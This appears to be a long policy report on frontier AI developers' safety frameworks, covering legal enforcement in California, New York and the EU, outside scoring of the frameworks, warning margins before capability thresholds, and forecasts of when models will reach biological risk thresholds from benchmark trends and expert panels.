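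California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. A company that promised specific filters and then switched them off would clearly be in violation, but one that promised to reduce a risk "sufficiently" could argue that it had done so. A $1 million fine is also small for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing.

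*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, describes the law's main purpose as producing evidence for later policy. The state trusts companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the reasons for them, and gives public bodies the power to check the companies' claims. How much this achieves depends partly on how detailed the state requires the frameworks to be, because officials will have little to check if it accepts vague ones.

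New York and Illinois have followed California's approach. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It makes publication and accurate reporting enforceable but, like SB 53, sets no capability threshold of its own.

The EU's Code of Practice is more demanding about thresholds. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models, and signatories send their frameworks to the EU AI Office. They must define risk tiers by what a model can do, include at least one tier that their models have not reached, and estimate when their models will reach it. They may proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Fines under the AI Act can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer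 still writes the tiers, but a regulator can ask whether they are adequate and whether the company followed them.

OpenAI and Anthropic also keep their legal and voluntary commitments in separate documents. OpenAI (2026) uses its Frontier Governance Framework for regulators and its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. A company might therefore be able to break a promise in its better-known policy without violating the framework it published for regulators. A court or regulator would have to decide whether the voluntary promise is also binding.

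### How outsiders rate the frameworks

Whether a regulator can enforce a framework depends on how specific the developer's promises are, and the fullest outside assessment suggests that most are vague. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%.

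| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from combining the best practices of all twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| **Overall** | 18% | 54% |

The last column is useful because it compares the companies with what some of them already do. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could borrow methods from older industries without waiting for new research. For example, seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit.

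All twelve scored below 25% for stating how much risk they would accept. Without a stated limit, nobody outside the company can say whether its safeguards are good enough, which helps explain why words like "sufficiently" cause so much trouble. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification, and that several measured their risk relative to competitors', which could lead all of them to lower their standards together.

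Stelling and colleagues scored what the companies had written, which may differ from what they do, so Anthropic's 34% is not a measure of its safety. They checked whether a commitment was present more than whether it was any good, and the scoring involved judgement. A company could raise its score by writing a better document without changing its behaviour, or get no credit for careful work that it never wrote down. The scores also predate Anthropic's version 3 and Google's 2026 revision, so they may not reflect those companies' current policies.

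### Why open-weight models escape most of these duties

Most of the safeguards described here work only if the developer runs the model on its own computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it somewhere else, where the developer can't check requests, vet users, notice suspicious patterns or ban accounts. Protecting the weights from theft is also pointless once the developer has published them.

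A developer can't withdraw an open-weight model if something goes wrong. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, biological misuse is relatively low-stakes for models that run on a company's servers, because small-scale misuse would probably come first and the company could then take the model down. This reasoning is too optimistic if the first serious misuse is a large attack, and it doesn't apply to open-weight models.

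SB 53 and the strictest EU rules cover the largest developers, including those that release open-weight models. But requiring a developer to write a framework does not ensure that safeguards will keep working when other people run the model on their own computers. The important decisions therefore come before release, when the developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, test the model as an attacker would use it, or decide not to publish the weights. To meet Anthropic's recommended standard, the developer of an open-weight model past the novice threshold would have to argue convincingly that, even without filters or monitoring, the model would not make small groups significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It is hard to see how a developer could make that argument about a model that actually had the ability the threshold describes.

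Open-weight models trail the best closed ones, so safeguards on closed models keep a new ability out of most attackers' hands for some time. Once an open-weight model has the same ability, OpenAI and Google could cite that model when they decide how much protection to keep. They could go on citing it even if its developer regretted the release, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

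## Warning margins and developers' own forecasts

Safeguards take months to build, and developers test their models only at intervals. If a developer starts building filters only after finding that a model has crossed a threshold, the model will be dangerous and unprotected until they are finished. If the developer has already published the weights, the filters will come too late. To have safeguards ready in time, a developer has to know that a threshold is close before a model crosses it.

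Published policies give some idea of how long preparation takes. Google DeepMind announced its first framework in May 2024 and aimed to have it running by early 2025. In October 2024, Anthropic expected its ASL-3 security standard to require roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on security and related tasks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the EU's Code of Practice, requires a developer to check that thousands of hours of attacks on its safeguards cannot produce a universal jailbreak. Ten people working full-time would need about two months to complete 3,000 hours, and longer if they found such a jailbreak and had to start again.

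### Alert thresholds and safety buffers

Google sets an alert threshold below each critical level. In the first version of its framework, Google DeepMind planned "early warning evaluations" with a pass mark low enough that a model would pass them before reaching the critical level. The distance between the pass mark and the critical level is the safety buffer. By February 2025, Google DeepMind was calling the pass mark an alert threshold. In its current framework, Google describes alert thresholds as "marginally earlier" than the critical levels and may base them on experts' assessments as well as test scores.

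The size of the buffer should depend on how often the developer tests its models. Google DeepMind originally aimed to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Anthropic allowed six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements between tests, and it used calendar time because it had no good measure of how much they added. In its template, METR suggests testing at every doubling of effective compute, and before a model gets new tools or more employees get access to it.

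Anthropic's 2024 policy had an effect similar to a safety buffer, though it did not use that term. To clear a model, the company had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold unless widely available ways of improving a finished model advanced surprisingly fast. Staff also had to make informal forecasts of whether test results would improve before the next full round. For its threshold on automating AI research, Anthropic added an earlier checkpoint, which a model reached if it could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic aimed to have its ASL-3 security in place, or nearly so, by the time a model reached this checkpoint. The checkpoint was effectively an alert threshold, and it was much easier to test for than the ability to replace a researcher.

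Google no longer gives a fixed testing interval, but it may test more often or adjust an alert threshold if progress makes the buffer too small. This is flexible, but outsiders can't judge whether the buffer is big enough because they don't know how often Google tests or how far the alert threshold is from the capability threshold.

Google only recently added the option of moving an alert threshold when a model still seems far from the critical level. As of September 2025, it planned to add further assessments in such cases. Moving the threshold makes sense if the original threshold was too low, but a company that is keen to release a model could move it too far.

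The tracked levels that Google added in April 2026 should give some extra warning, because a developer with some safeguards already in place has less left to build.

### When a warning comes early enough

In the worst case, a model passes the alert threshold the day after a test. The developer doesn't find out until the next test, and then it has to prepare its safeguards while its models continue to improve. The warning comes early enough if

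*gap between alert and threshold > progress per month × (months between tests + months to prepare)*

Suppose the developer of Larch, the invented model from earlier sections, measures dangerous ability on a scale from 0 to 100. The capability threshold is 80 and the alert threshold is 60, so the gap is 20 points. The developer tests every three months and needs five months to prepare. The table shows what happens if its models improve by two or four points a month.

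| | 2 points a month | 4 points a month |
|---|---|---|
| Gap needed | 2 × (3 + 5) = 16 points | 4 × (3 + 5) = 32 points |
| Actual gap | 20 points | 20 points |
| Time from alert to threshold | 10 months | 5 months |
| Longest time until safeguards are ready | 8 months | 8 months |
| Result | 2 months to spare | 3 months without safeguards |

Testing more often doesn't solve the problem at the faster rate. With monthly tests, the developer would still need a gap of 24 points, and even with continuous testing it would finish its safeguards just as the model reached the threshold. The developer could instead lower the alert threshold to below 48 or cut preparation to less than two months. The calculation assumes that the developer acts on a test result immediately, but Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed about a month for testing and deciding, which would use up half of the spare time at the slower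 rate.

The developer can also stop improving the model until the safeguards are ready. Under Google DeepMind's first framework, if a model passed the early warning tests before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause further development or deployment, or take other steps such as running more precise tests. OpenAI's partial pause in work on Astra in August 2026 served a similar purpose in cybersecurity. A pause makes up for a margin that is too small, but only if the developer accepts the delay.

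Tying tests to effective compute solves part of the problem, because faster progress brings the next test forward. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a sixfold increase takes about nine months. If tenfold growth takes only six months, the sixfold increase takes less than five. But building safeguards takes the same number of months at either rate. During five months of preparation, effective compute would grow 2.6-fold at the slower rate and 6.8-fold at the faster one. To cover both the wait for a test and the preparation, the buffer would have to be about 16-fold at the slower rate and 41-fold at the faster one.

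*DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets Google DeepMind's original buffer as at least sixfold, large enough that models would not reach a critical level between tests. In the worst case, a buffer of exactly that size would leave no time to prepare, and safety would depend on the company's promise to put the model on hold.

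Real margins are harder to calculate than Larch's. A CBRN threshold describes how much a model helps people, and nobody knows which test score corresponds to it. Once a test saturates, the developer also can't use it to measure the remaining gap. After an alert, the developer therefore doesn't know whether its models will reach the threshold in two months or two years.

Progress can also come in jumps. An average gain of two points a month adds up to 24 points a year, but all 24 could come from one new model. If the previous model scored 59, just below the alert threshold, the new one would score 83 and pass the alert and capability thresholds at once. The developer would get no warning, even though the average rate of progress had not increased.

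A developer that trails the leaders can get some warning by watching them. METR's template cites the precautionary determinations for Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Under the template, any model that does about as well as these three on the same kinds of biology test is presumed to have reached the novice level, unless later evidence, such as a laboratory trial, indicates otherwise. The leading companies can't use other developers' models this way, so they have to make their own forecasts.

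### What developers predicted

Developers' public statements about what was coming have mostly been short and undated. The table compares three of them with later events.

| Statement | What followed |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, May 2024: its framework should be in place by early 2025, well before the risks materialise | In August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the CBRN alert threshold |
| OpenAI, April 2025: its models are "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices make known biological threats and should cross that threshold in the near future | In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High; in November 2026, it determined that the GPT-6.2 models were High |
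| Anthropic, June 2026: Mythos 5 is near the novel-threat threshold | In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had not reached it, "with some uncertainty" |

Google DeepMind's prediction seems to have been roughly right, since an alert threshold is meant to be reached before the critical level. But the warning came only months after the company's target date for having its framework running. A half-year delay would have left very little margin.

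OpenAI's prediction is harder to score. Forecasting AI Futures quotes both the April 2025 statement and OpenAI's later comment that it had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5, released that August, could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had predicted that its models would gain an ability, but when it applied the safeguards three months later, it hadn't established that they had it. It didn't say that a model had definitely reached the threshold until 19 months after the prediction. "The near future" could describe three months, and perhaps 19, so the prediction was almost impossible to get wrong.

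OpenAI's statement was still useful as a warning. In the same month, OpenAI reported that o3 and o4-mini could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. Together, the two statements gave outsiders good reason to expect safeguards against misuse by novices soon, and those safeguards came within three months. But OpenAI's wording did not give outsiders a particular date to plan for.

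In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the novice threshold, though it had ruled this out for its previous model. The company had published detailed requirements for its ASL-3 safeguards seven months earlier, so it did not have to start from scratch. But it narrowed its security standard in the month of the release, possibly because it had run short of time.

Anthropic's June 2026 statement on the novel-threat threshold describes how close one model was to crossing it, but doesn't predict when a later model will. The September result is consistent with the next model crossing the threshold or with a crossing several years away. Anthropic could make the statement more useful by adding a probability and a date.

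### The EU duty to estimate timelines

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires signatories to estimate, for each risk with defined tiers, when they expect to have a model that reaches a higher tier than any of their current models. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. Signatories may draw on surveys, combined forecasts and estimates made with other developers, but they must justify the result and explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

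The wording is about when a company will *have* such a model, so a model that exists only inside the company counts. It also makes the estimate about a tier the company has not yet reached. OpenAI and Anthropic already treat their best models as past the novice threshold, so under their current definitions a biological estimate would be for the novel-threat threshold, which has the weakest tests.

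In METR's template, a company gives the dates by which it sees a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of exceeding its current tier, and explains its reasons. Suppose Larch's developer gives 4, 12 and 30 months, and needs five months to prepare its safeguards. There is then at least a 10% chance that a model will exceed the tier before the safeguards are ready, even though the median leaves plenty of time. If a missed danger is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, as in the earlier example, the developer should start work immediately. A single date, or a range such as "2027 to 2030", would not show the chance of exceeding the tier that early.

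The code makes such estimates part of a continuing process. Signatories must use their best efforts to gather relevant information from models already in use. They must keep their frameworks up to date and record what changed in each revision and why. When they judge whether a risk is acceptable, they must also add a safety margin that accounts for possible improvements after testing and the past accuracy of similar assessments. A company that previously forecast capabilities to arrive later than they did should therefore use a larger margin.

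The public may see little of developers' forecasts. Signatories to the code must give the EU AI Office an unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it, but METR's template provides for publishing summaries only "as necessary". Google DeepMind wrote in 2024 that it intended to forecast when its models would reach critical levels. The public version of Google's current framework, published nine months after the code, contains no estimate for any level, so outsiders can't compare any forecast Google may have made with what happens.

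### What a developer gains from its forecast

Developers have information that outside forecasters lack, including test results for unreleased models, the amount of computing power they plan to use, and the start date of the next training run. They can also change their plans. When Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next frontier model from November 2026 to January 2027, forecasts based on the old schedule would have predicted new capabilities too early.

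The developer also has incentives that can bias its forecast. Under the EU code, a signatory that can reasonably foresee a risk soon becoming unacceptable must act before it proceeds, for example by restricting the model's release or adding safeguards. An early forecast can therefore cost money and delay a product, which gives the company a reason to predict a later date. But the company can also use an early forecast to show investors and customers that it expects to have very powerful models, and to strengthen the case for regulation it wants. Because the bias could go in either direction, outsiders can't correct for it by moving every estimate a year earlier.

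The code also treats information about a company's future plans as subject to change. That is reasonable, since a company shouldn't have to stick to a training schedule just because it told a regulator about it. But it reduces the consequences of a careless estimate, and the company can attribute almost any error to a change of plan.

A more basic problem is that the developer usually decides whether its own prediction has come true. If it predicted that a model would cross a threshold, it can fulfill the prediction by issuing a precautionary determination, and if it predicted otherwise, it can wait for stronger evidence. Neither choice requires dishonesty, because the evidence near a threshold is ambiguous enough to support both.

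Developers could partly avoid this by forecasting test results as well as determinations. For example, OpenAI could give the probability that, by a certain date, one of its models will reach the company's mark of 0.60 on the human-protein test, where Astra's best score was 0.40. Outsiders could check the forecast against the next few system cards. OpenAI would still run the test, and a model that reached the mark might not be able to help anyone make a new weapon. But a series of such forecasts would show whether the company tends to expect progress too early or too late.

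The code allows developers to make estimates jointly, which would make it harder for one company to choose a convenient date. Joint estimates would help less if every participant wanted to avoid the consequences of an early warning. Independent forecasters have less to gain from a particular answer, but they have to work with the results developers choose to publish.

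## Forecasting a crossing from capability trends

Anyone with a few years of published results can forecast a crossing by extending a trend. The forecaster picks a measure that rises as models improve, fits a curve to past results, decides which value of the measure stands for the threshold, and reads off the date when the curve reaches that value. Forecasters usually fit the curve only to models that set a record at release, because the best model will reach a threshold first. Every step adds uncertainty, so the result should be a range of dates. Researchers have put most of their effort into the curve, but the choice of threshold value can affect the date more and is based on far less evidence.

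### Choosing a curve

A straight line through past test scores eventually rises above 100%, which is impossible, so forecasters use an S-shaped curve instead. They assume that the odds of a correct answer (the share right divided by the share wrong) grow by a constant factor each year. If the odds triple every year, a score of 10% becomes 25% after one year, then 50%, 75% and 90%. The score rises slowly near 0% and 100% and faster in the middle, even though the odds grow at a constant rate.

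On the Virology Capabilities Test, o3 scored 43.8% in April 2025, and a pre-release GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% in SecureBio's test a year later. The odds of a correct answer grew by a factor of 1.39. At that rate, models would reach 80% in about spring 2030. But GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 57.8% with refusals left out, and a curve from o3 to Astra reaches 80% in about May 2029, almost a year earlier. A proper fit would use more than two models, but the forecaster would still have to guess the highest achievable score. If the answer key is wrong on a tenth of the questions, even a perfect model will score only about 90%.

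A time horizon has no ceiling. METR (2026) tests each model on about 230 tasks that take skilled people from one second to more than 20 hours, and fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate at different task lengths. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%. The best models' horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019, doubling at fairly regular intervals, so the forecast is

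*time to target = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)*

If the current horizon is wrong by a factor of two, the forecast date moves by only one doubling time. An error in the doubling time adds up with each doubling, so it moves the date more when the target is further away.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR doesn't fit a curve that levels off because it has seen no slowdown and because small differences in the early data would produce very different ceilings. This is reasonable, but it means that the forecast can't predict a slowdown.

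*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, shows one way to put a range around the forecast date. It resamples the models 10,000 times, fits a trend to each sample, and reports the middle 90% of the resulting dates. This range covers variation among the models, but not uncertainty about METR's tasks or the chance that the trend will change.

A forecaster can also use models' scores on common tests to predict how they will do on a test that few models have taken. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 models on standard tests. A single number, roughly a weighted average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three numbers accounted for about 97%. They used S-shaped curves to link these numbers to harder tasks, and accurately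 predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from the results of weaker models. These scaling laws are "observational" because they come from existing models, so nobody has to train new ones at different sizes. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), observational laws predict more accurately than laws that use only computing power and model size.

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast test scores by date. They extended the trend in models' general ability in a straight line, then converted ability into a test score with an S-shaped curve. To check the method, they predicted later models' scores from earlier models' results. The best version had a typical error of about 8 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when they predicted scores directly from dates. An 8-point error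 is as large as the gain on the Virology Capabilities Test in the year between o3 and GPT-5.5.

Elicitation, the work of getting the best performance out of a model, made a much bigger difference. Pimpale and colleagues predicted that in January 2026 models would score 54% on a software engineering test with a simple setup and 87% with the best publicly known one. A forecaster therefore also has to estimate how much effort users will put into elicitation.

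### The 8-hour forecast

In 2025 Alvin Ånestrand, who writes Forecasting AI Futures, used METR's time horizons to estimate when AI would be able to help experts develop new biological weapons. Most biological tests concerned novices, so he had little biological data to extrapolate from. He reasoned that a model that could do complex tasks taking an expert about 8 hours could automate much of the experts' work, even if it was less intelligent than the experts. He therefore used an 8-hour horizon as a proxy for the threshold.

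GPT-5, released that August, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Eight hours is 3.5 times as long, or 1.8 doublings. At four months per doubling, the trend would reach 8 hours in about seven months, in March 2026. Ånestrand rounded up to two doublings and gave April.

In January 2026, METR (2026) published a new estimate of 214 minutes for GPT-5, based on more tasks. That is only 1.2 doublings short of 8 hours, so the same method now put the crossing at the end of December 2025, although GPT-5 was no more capable than before. METR's confidence interval ran from 117 to 480 minutes. At the upper end, GPT-5 was already at 8 hours at release, and at the lower end, the trend would not have reached 8 hours until April 2026. The new tasks also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, which moves the central date to November 2025.

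Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, had a time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, still below the proxy threshold. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart in February 2026. In March, METR made a correction that lowered recent models' results by up to 20%, and the model's corrected horizon is 11 hours 59 minutes. By that measurement, a model passed the proxy threshold a month or two before Ånestrand expected, and a month or more after the revised dates.

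Even this result depends on how METR analyses the data. If it leaves out the tasks it has made public, Opus 4.6's horizon falls to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that a few tasks of a kind Opus 4.6 does well had a large effect. METR also found that fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent models' horizons by up to 35%, and the full 35% would put Opus 4.6 just under 8 hours. But some model had almost certainly passed 8 hours by May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

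Ånestrand also considered a stricter proxy, an 80% chance of success on 8-hour tasks. He assumed that the 80% horizon is about a quarter of the 50% horizon, which gave December 2026. For Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was only about a tenth of the 50% horizon, or a little over an hour. Reaching 8 hours from there takes nearly three doublings, which gives early 2027. Some alternative curves double the 80% horizon, which brings the date forward by four months. Ånestrand expected models to reach the threshold itself in late 2026, close to the stricter date, so it would be unfair to judge his forecast only by the easier proxy.

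### From software tasks to biology

Passing the proxy did not show whether any model had passed the threshold. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below the threshold in June 2026, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has since declared a crossing in biology. Helping to develop a weapon may be much harder than 8 hours of software work, or a model may have crossed the threshold without the developers' tests detecting it. The horizon can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because nobody has established what horizon a model at the threshold would have. Ånestrand himself called such measures "at best very weak proxies".

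He gave a reason for choosing a task of about 8 hours, but someone could make a similar case for a longer one. The table extends the trend from Opus 4.6 to the other task lengths used in *The Customer Is the Builder*.

| Horizon that stands for the threshold | Doubling every 89 days (trend since 2024) | Doubling every 196 days (trend since 2019) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours (a day) | Passed by February 2026 | Passed by February 2026 |
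| 40 hours (a week) | July 2026 | January 2027 |
| 167 hours (a month) | January 2027 | February 2028 |
| 2,000 hours (a year) | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Choosing a year of work instead of a day moves the date by almost two years on the faster trend and four on the slower one. By comparison, the new measurement of GPT-5 moved it by less than three months. METR also can't check whether a model reached 40 hours in July, because none of its tasks is over 30 hours long.

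Before applying the software trend to biology, forecasters would have to show that horizons in biology grow in a similar way. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks. On science questions, mathematics and programming, models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. On visual computer-use tasks, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. In self-driving, horizons doubled about every 20 months.

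If time horizons in biological research were 50 times shorter than in software, they would be 5.6 doublings behind, or almost two years at four months per doubling. The delay would be far longer if they grew as slowly as horizons in self-driving. METR's comparison included no laboratory biology, and it listed ProtocolQA, which tests models on faulty laboratory procedures, only as a possible future experiment.

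A biology horizon would also need tasks with known human completion times. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie et al., 2026) gave agents 20 tasks, each requiring them to repeat a published biology study's analysis from the raw data. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced 48% of the required results closely enough to preserve their scientific meaning. The average attempt took the agent 6.8 hours, which isn't comparable with METR's horizons because those are based on human completion times. The paper also describes GeneBench-Pro, a set of 129 problems whose creators estimate that each would take an expert 10 to 40 hours. Researchers could use problems like these to measure a horizon if they added shorter ones and timed people doing them.

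That would still be a horizon for data analysis. BixBench3 tasks specify which methods to use, so they don't test whether the agent can choose an analysis worth doing. In Anthropic's view, Mythos 5's main weaknesses were a lack of new ideas and poor judgement, but a model with these weaknesses might still score highly on BixBench3.

The last link is from test scores to how much a model helps people. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a regression, in which researchers use human trials of older models to find weights that convert benchmark scores into uplift:

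*uplift ≈ weight₁ × score₁ + weight₂ × score₂ + …*

They could then predict a new model's uplift from its scores, and run further trials only as spot checks or for models whose predicted uplift passed a set limit. Under the proposal, the best predictors for biology can differ from those for cyberattacks, so a software test might get very little weight for biology, depending on the data.

The main difficulty is the lack of trials. A regression on five benchmarks has five weights, so researchers would need comparable trials of at least five models to estimate them, and far more to estimate them well. The published laboratory trials used different tasks, involved novices and found no clear overall effect. Anterola and colleagues also identify experts' estimates of uplift at each stage of an attack as a key missing input. No published study appears to connect a software horizon to the novel-threat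 threshold.

### Biology and chemistry scores up to 2026

Extrapolating from biology scores avoids having to infer biology capability from software trends, and there are now enough scores to try it. SecureBio's public dashboard covers more than three years and nine companies. The table gives its scores for several OpenAI models on the Virology Capabilities Test and on World Class Bio, SecureBio's test of rare specialist knowledge. Some scores leave out questions the model refused.

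| Model | Released | Virology Capabilities Test | World Class Bio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | Late 2025 | – | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Early 2026 | – | 57.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Mid-2026 | – | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 57.8% | 62% |

The virology scores rise steadily, but the World Class Bio scores go up and down. Someone who fitted a trend to that test's scores in April 2026 would have predicted little progress or even a decline, just before the largest jump in the series.

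A forecaster can use these series to predict future scores on the same tests, but not to predict when models will cross the novice threshold. Models have already passed the human baselines on both tests, and nobody knows which higher score, if any, corresponds to the threshold. In SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, a departing researcher names how to measure AI that outperforms all human experts as one of the field's most pressing problems.

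Saturation also makes progress harder to see. A rise from 95% to 98% multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.6, the same as a rise from 50% to 72%. But on a 100-question test, the first rise is only three more correct answers, which could easily be due to luck or mistakes in the answer key.

One solution is to combine tests. If enough models have taken both an easy test and a hard one, researchers can work out how much harder the second is and place both on a single scale. They can then follow progress on the hard test after the easy one saturates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does this for general ability and projects the trend among the best models forward, but warns that the method does not account for what drives the trend. All the models that advanced the frontier after October 2024 were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, so the recent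 trend partly reflects one new technique. SecureBio's dashboard has a similar combined score for biology, the Bio Capabilities Index.

Researchers can also look at which individual tasks models have learned to do. In the RAND report *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many tasks are no longer informative, but some hard ones still separate the models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real-world risks. An average score can hide such gains. For example, a rise from 80 to 90 tasks solved out of 100 looks modest, but it means models have solved half the tasks they previously couldn't.

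Both approaches give forecasters something to extrapolate again, but neither shows where a CBRN threshold lies on the new scale or which of the hard tasks a model has to solve to reach it.

For the novel-threat threshold, the best candidates for a trend forecast are OpenAI's four tests for Critical, which are not saturated and have published marks. But their histories are short, and OpenAI expects to change three of the marks. Progress may also be uneven. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that leading models consistently matched or beat PhD biologists on well-documented technical procedures but had mixed results on tasks that required creativity. A trend based on the well-documented procedures would probably predict a crossing of the novel-threat threshold too early.

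For chemistry there is very little to extrapolate, because much of the evidence consists of ratings from small panels of experts.

### When open-weight models catch up

A forecast also needs to include the date when an open-weight model will reach the same capability level, because a developer's safeguards on a closed model protect the public much less after that. A forecaster estimates this date by adding a lag to the date when a closed model first reached the level. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months.

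Anthropic judged in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 had reached the novice threshold. If that was when closed models first reached it, and open-weight models trail them by four months, open-weight models would reach it in January 2027. But if Claude Opus 4 already had the ability in May 2025, when Anthropic first acted as a precaution, the same lag gives September 2025. The date closed models reached the threshold is therefore uncertain by 16 months, four times the lag.

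Saturated tests can still help forecast this second date. They can't measure how far the best closed models have advanced, but an open-weight model only has to match a score that a closed model has already reached. For example, a forecaster could track open-weight models until one reaches o3's 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test.

Epoch AI's lag describes general ability, and the lag in biology could be shorter. On BixBench3, the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 scored 0.47 and 0.46, compared with 0.48 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That suggests practically no lag in analysing biological data when the agent knows which methods to use. Open-weight models may still lag in the knowledge or judgement that a weapons project needs. The results also came out a week before Astra's release.

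The lag could also be longer, especially for biological design tools. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) predicts that gaps in data will widen the divide between open and proprietary models. A company that pays for its own laboratory measurements can keep them private, and other developers can't reproduce them by buying more computing power. Teran reported that an open competitor to AlphaFold 3 appeared within six months, but its developers could train it on protein structures that were already public. Developers of open-weight language models may also leave dangerous biology out of their training data, which would put their models further behind in this area than in programming.

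A closed model's filters block the most dangerous requests, so an open-weight model could become more useful to an attacker before it matches the closed model's ability. A forecast based on the general lag between open-weight and closed models would then predict this too late.

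## Forecasting a crossing from expert and market judgement

A forecaster who can't tell which test score corresponds to a threshold can ask well-informed people when they expect a model to cross it, and how dangerous that would be. They can consider evidence that can't be plotted as a trend, such as how hard laboratory work is or how cautious a company tends to be. But the answers depend heavily on who takes part and the wording of the question.

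### How panels produce a forecast

Most panels combine subject experts with superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a report on a regular survey by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), gives the usual definition. A superforecaster is someone who ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, or who was later among the best on the public site Good Judgment Open.

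There is no similar test for experts, so the recruitment method matters more. In 2022 FRI ran a tournament on existential risks with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, of whom 14 specialised in biological risk. Williams, who wrote up the biological results with FRI, warns that these 14 did not represent their field, because FRI had recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk. Eight were graduate students. Only seven of the 14 completed the final survey. Their median probability that pathogens would cause human extinction by 2100 was 1.01%, about 84 times the superforecasters' median of 0.012%.

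Organisers usually let participants learn from each other before they give a final answer. In a Delphi study, people answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) combines the Delphi method with a protocol called IDEA, in which each expert gives a range, a best guess and their confidence in the range. This is meant to reduce overconfidence. The same methodology includes a simulated Delphi study that replaces the experts with language models. This is appealing because human experts are scarce, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, lists checking such estimates against real outcomes as an unsolved problem.

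The organisers then combine the answers, usually by taking the median. Suppose five people put a risk at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%. The median is 0.3%, but the mean is 2.3%, mostly because of the 10% answer. Using the median keeps one extreme answer from distorting the result, but it also discounts that answer when the person who gave it knows something the others don't.

A conditional forecast is a probability given on the assumption that something else has happened. It splits a hard question into parts:

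*overall risk = P(ability) × risk with the ability + P(no ability) × risk without it*

People who disagree about the overall risk can use conditional forecasts to find out whether they disagree about how fast AI will improve or about what would happen if it did. A government can also use them to compare the risk with and without a policy. Williams notes that forecasters in the 2022 tournament had to guess which policies governments would adopt, and suggests asking for conditional forecasts instead.

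### The risk if models match virologists

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, summarises a study that used conditional forecasts. FRI surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters between December 2024 and February 2025, according to a TIME article reposted by Wish Pittsburgh. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Respondents estimated the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again under thirteen scenarios for what AI models would be able to do in early 2026.

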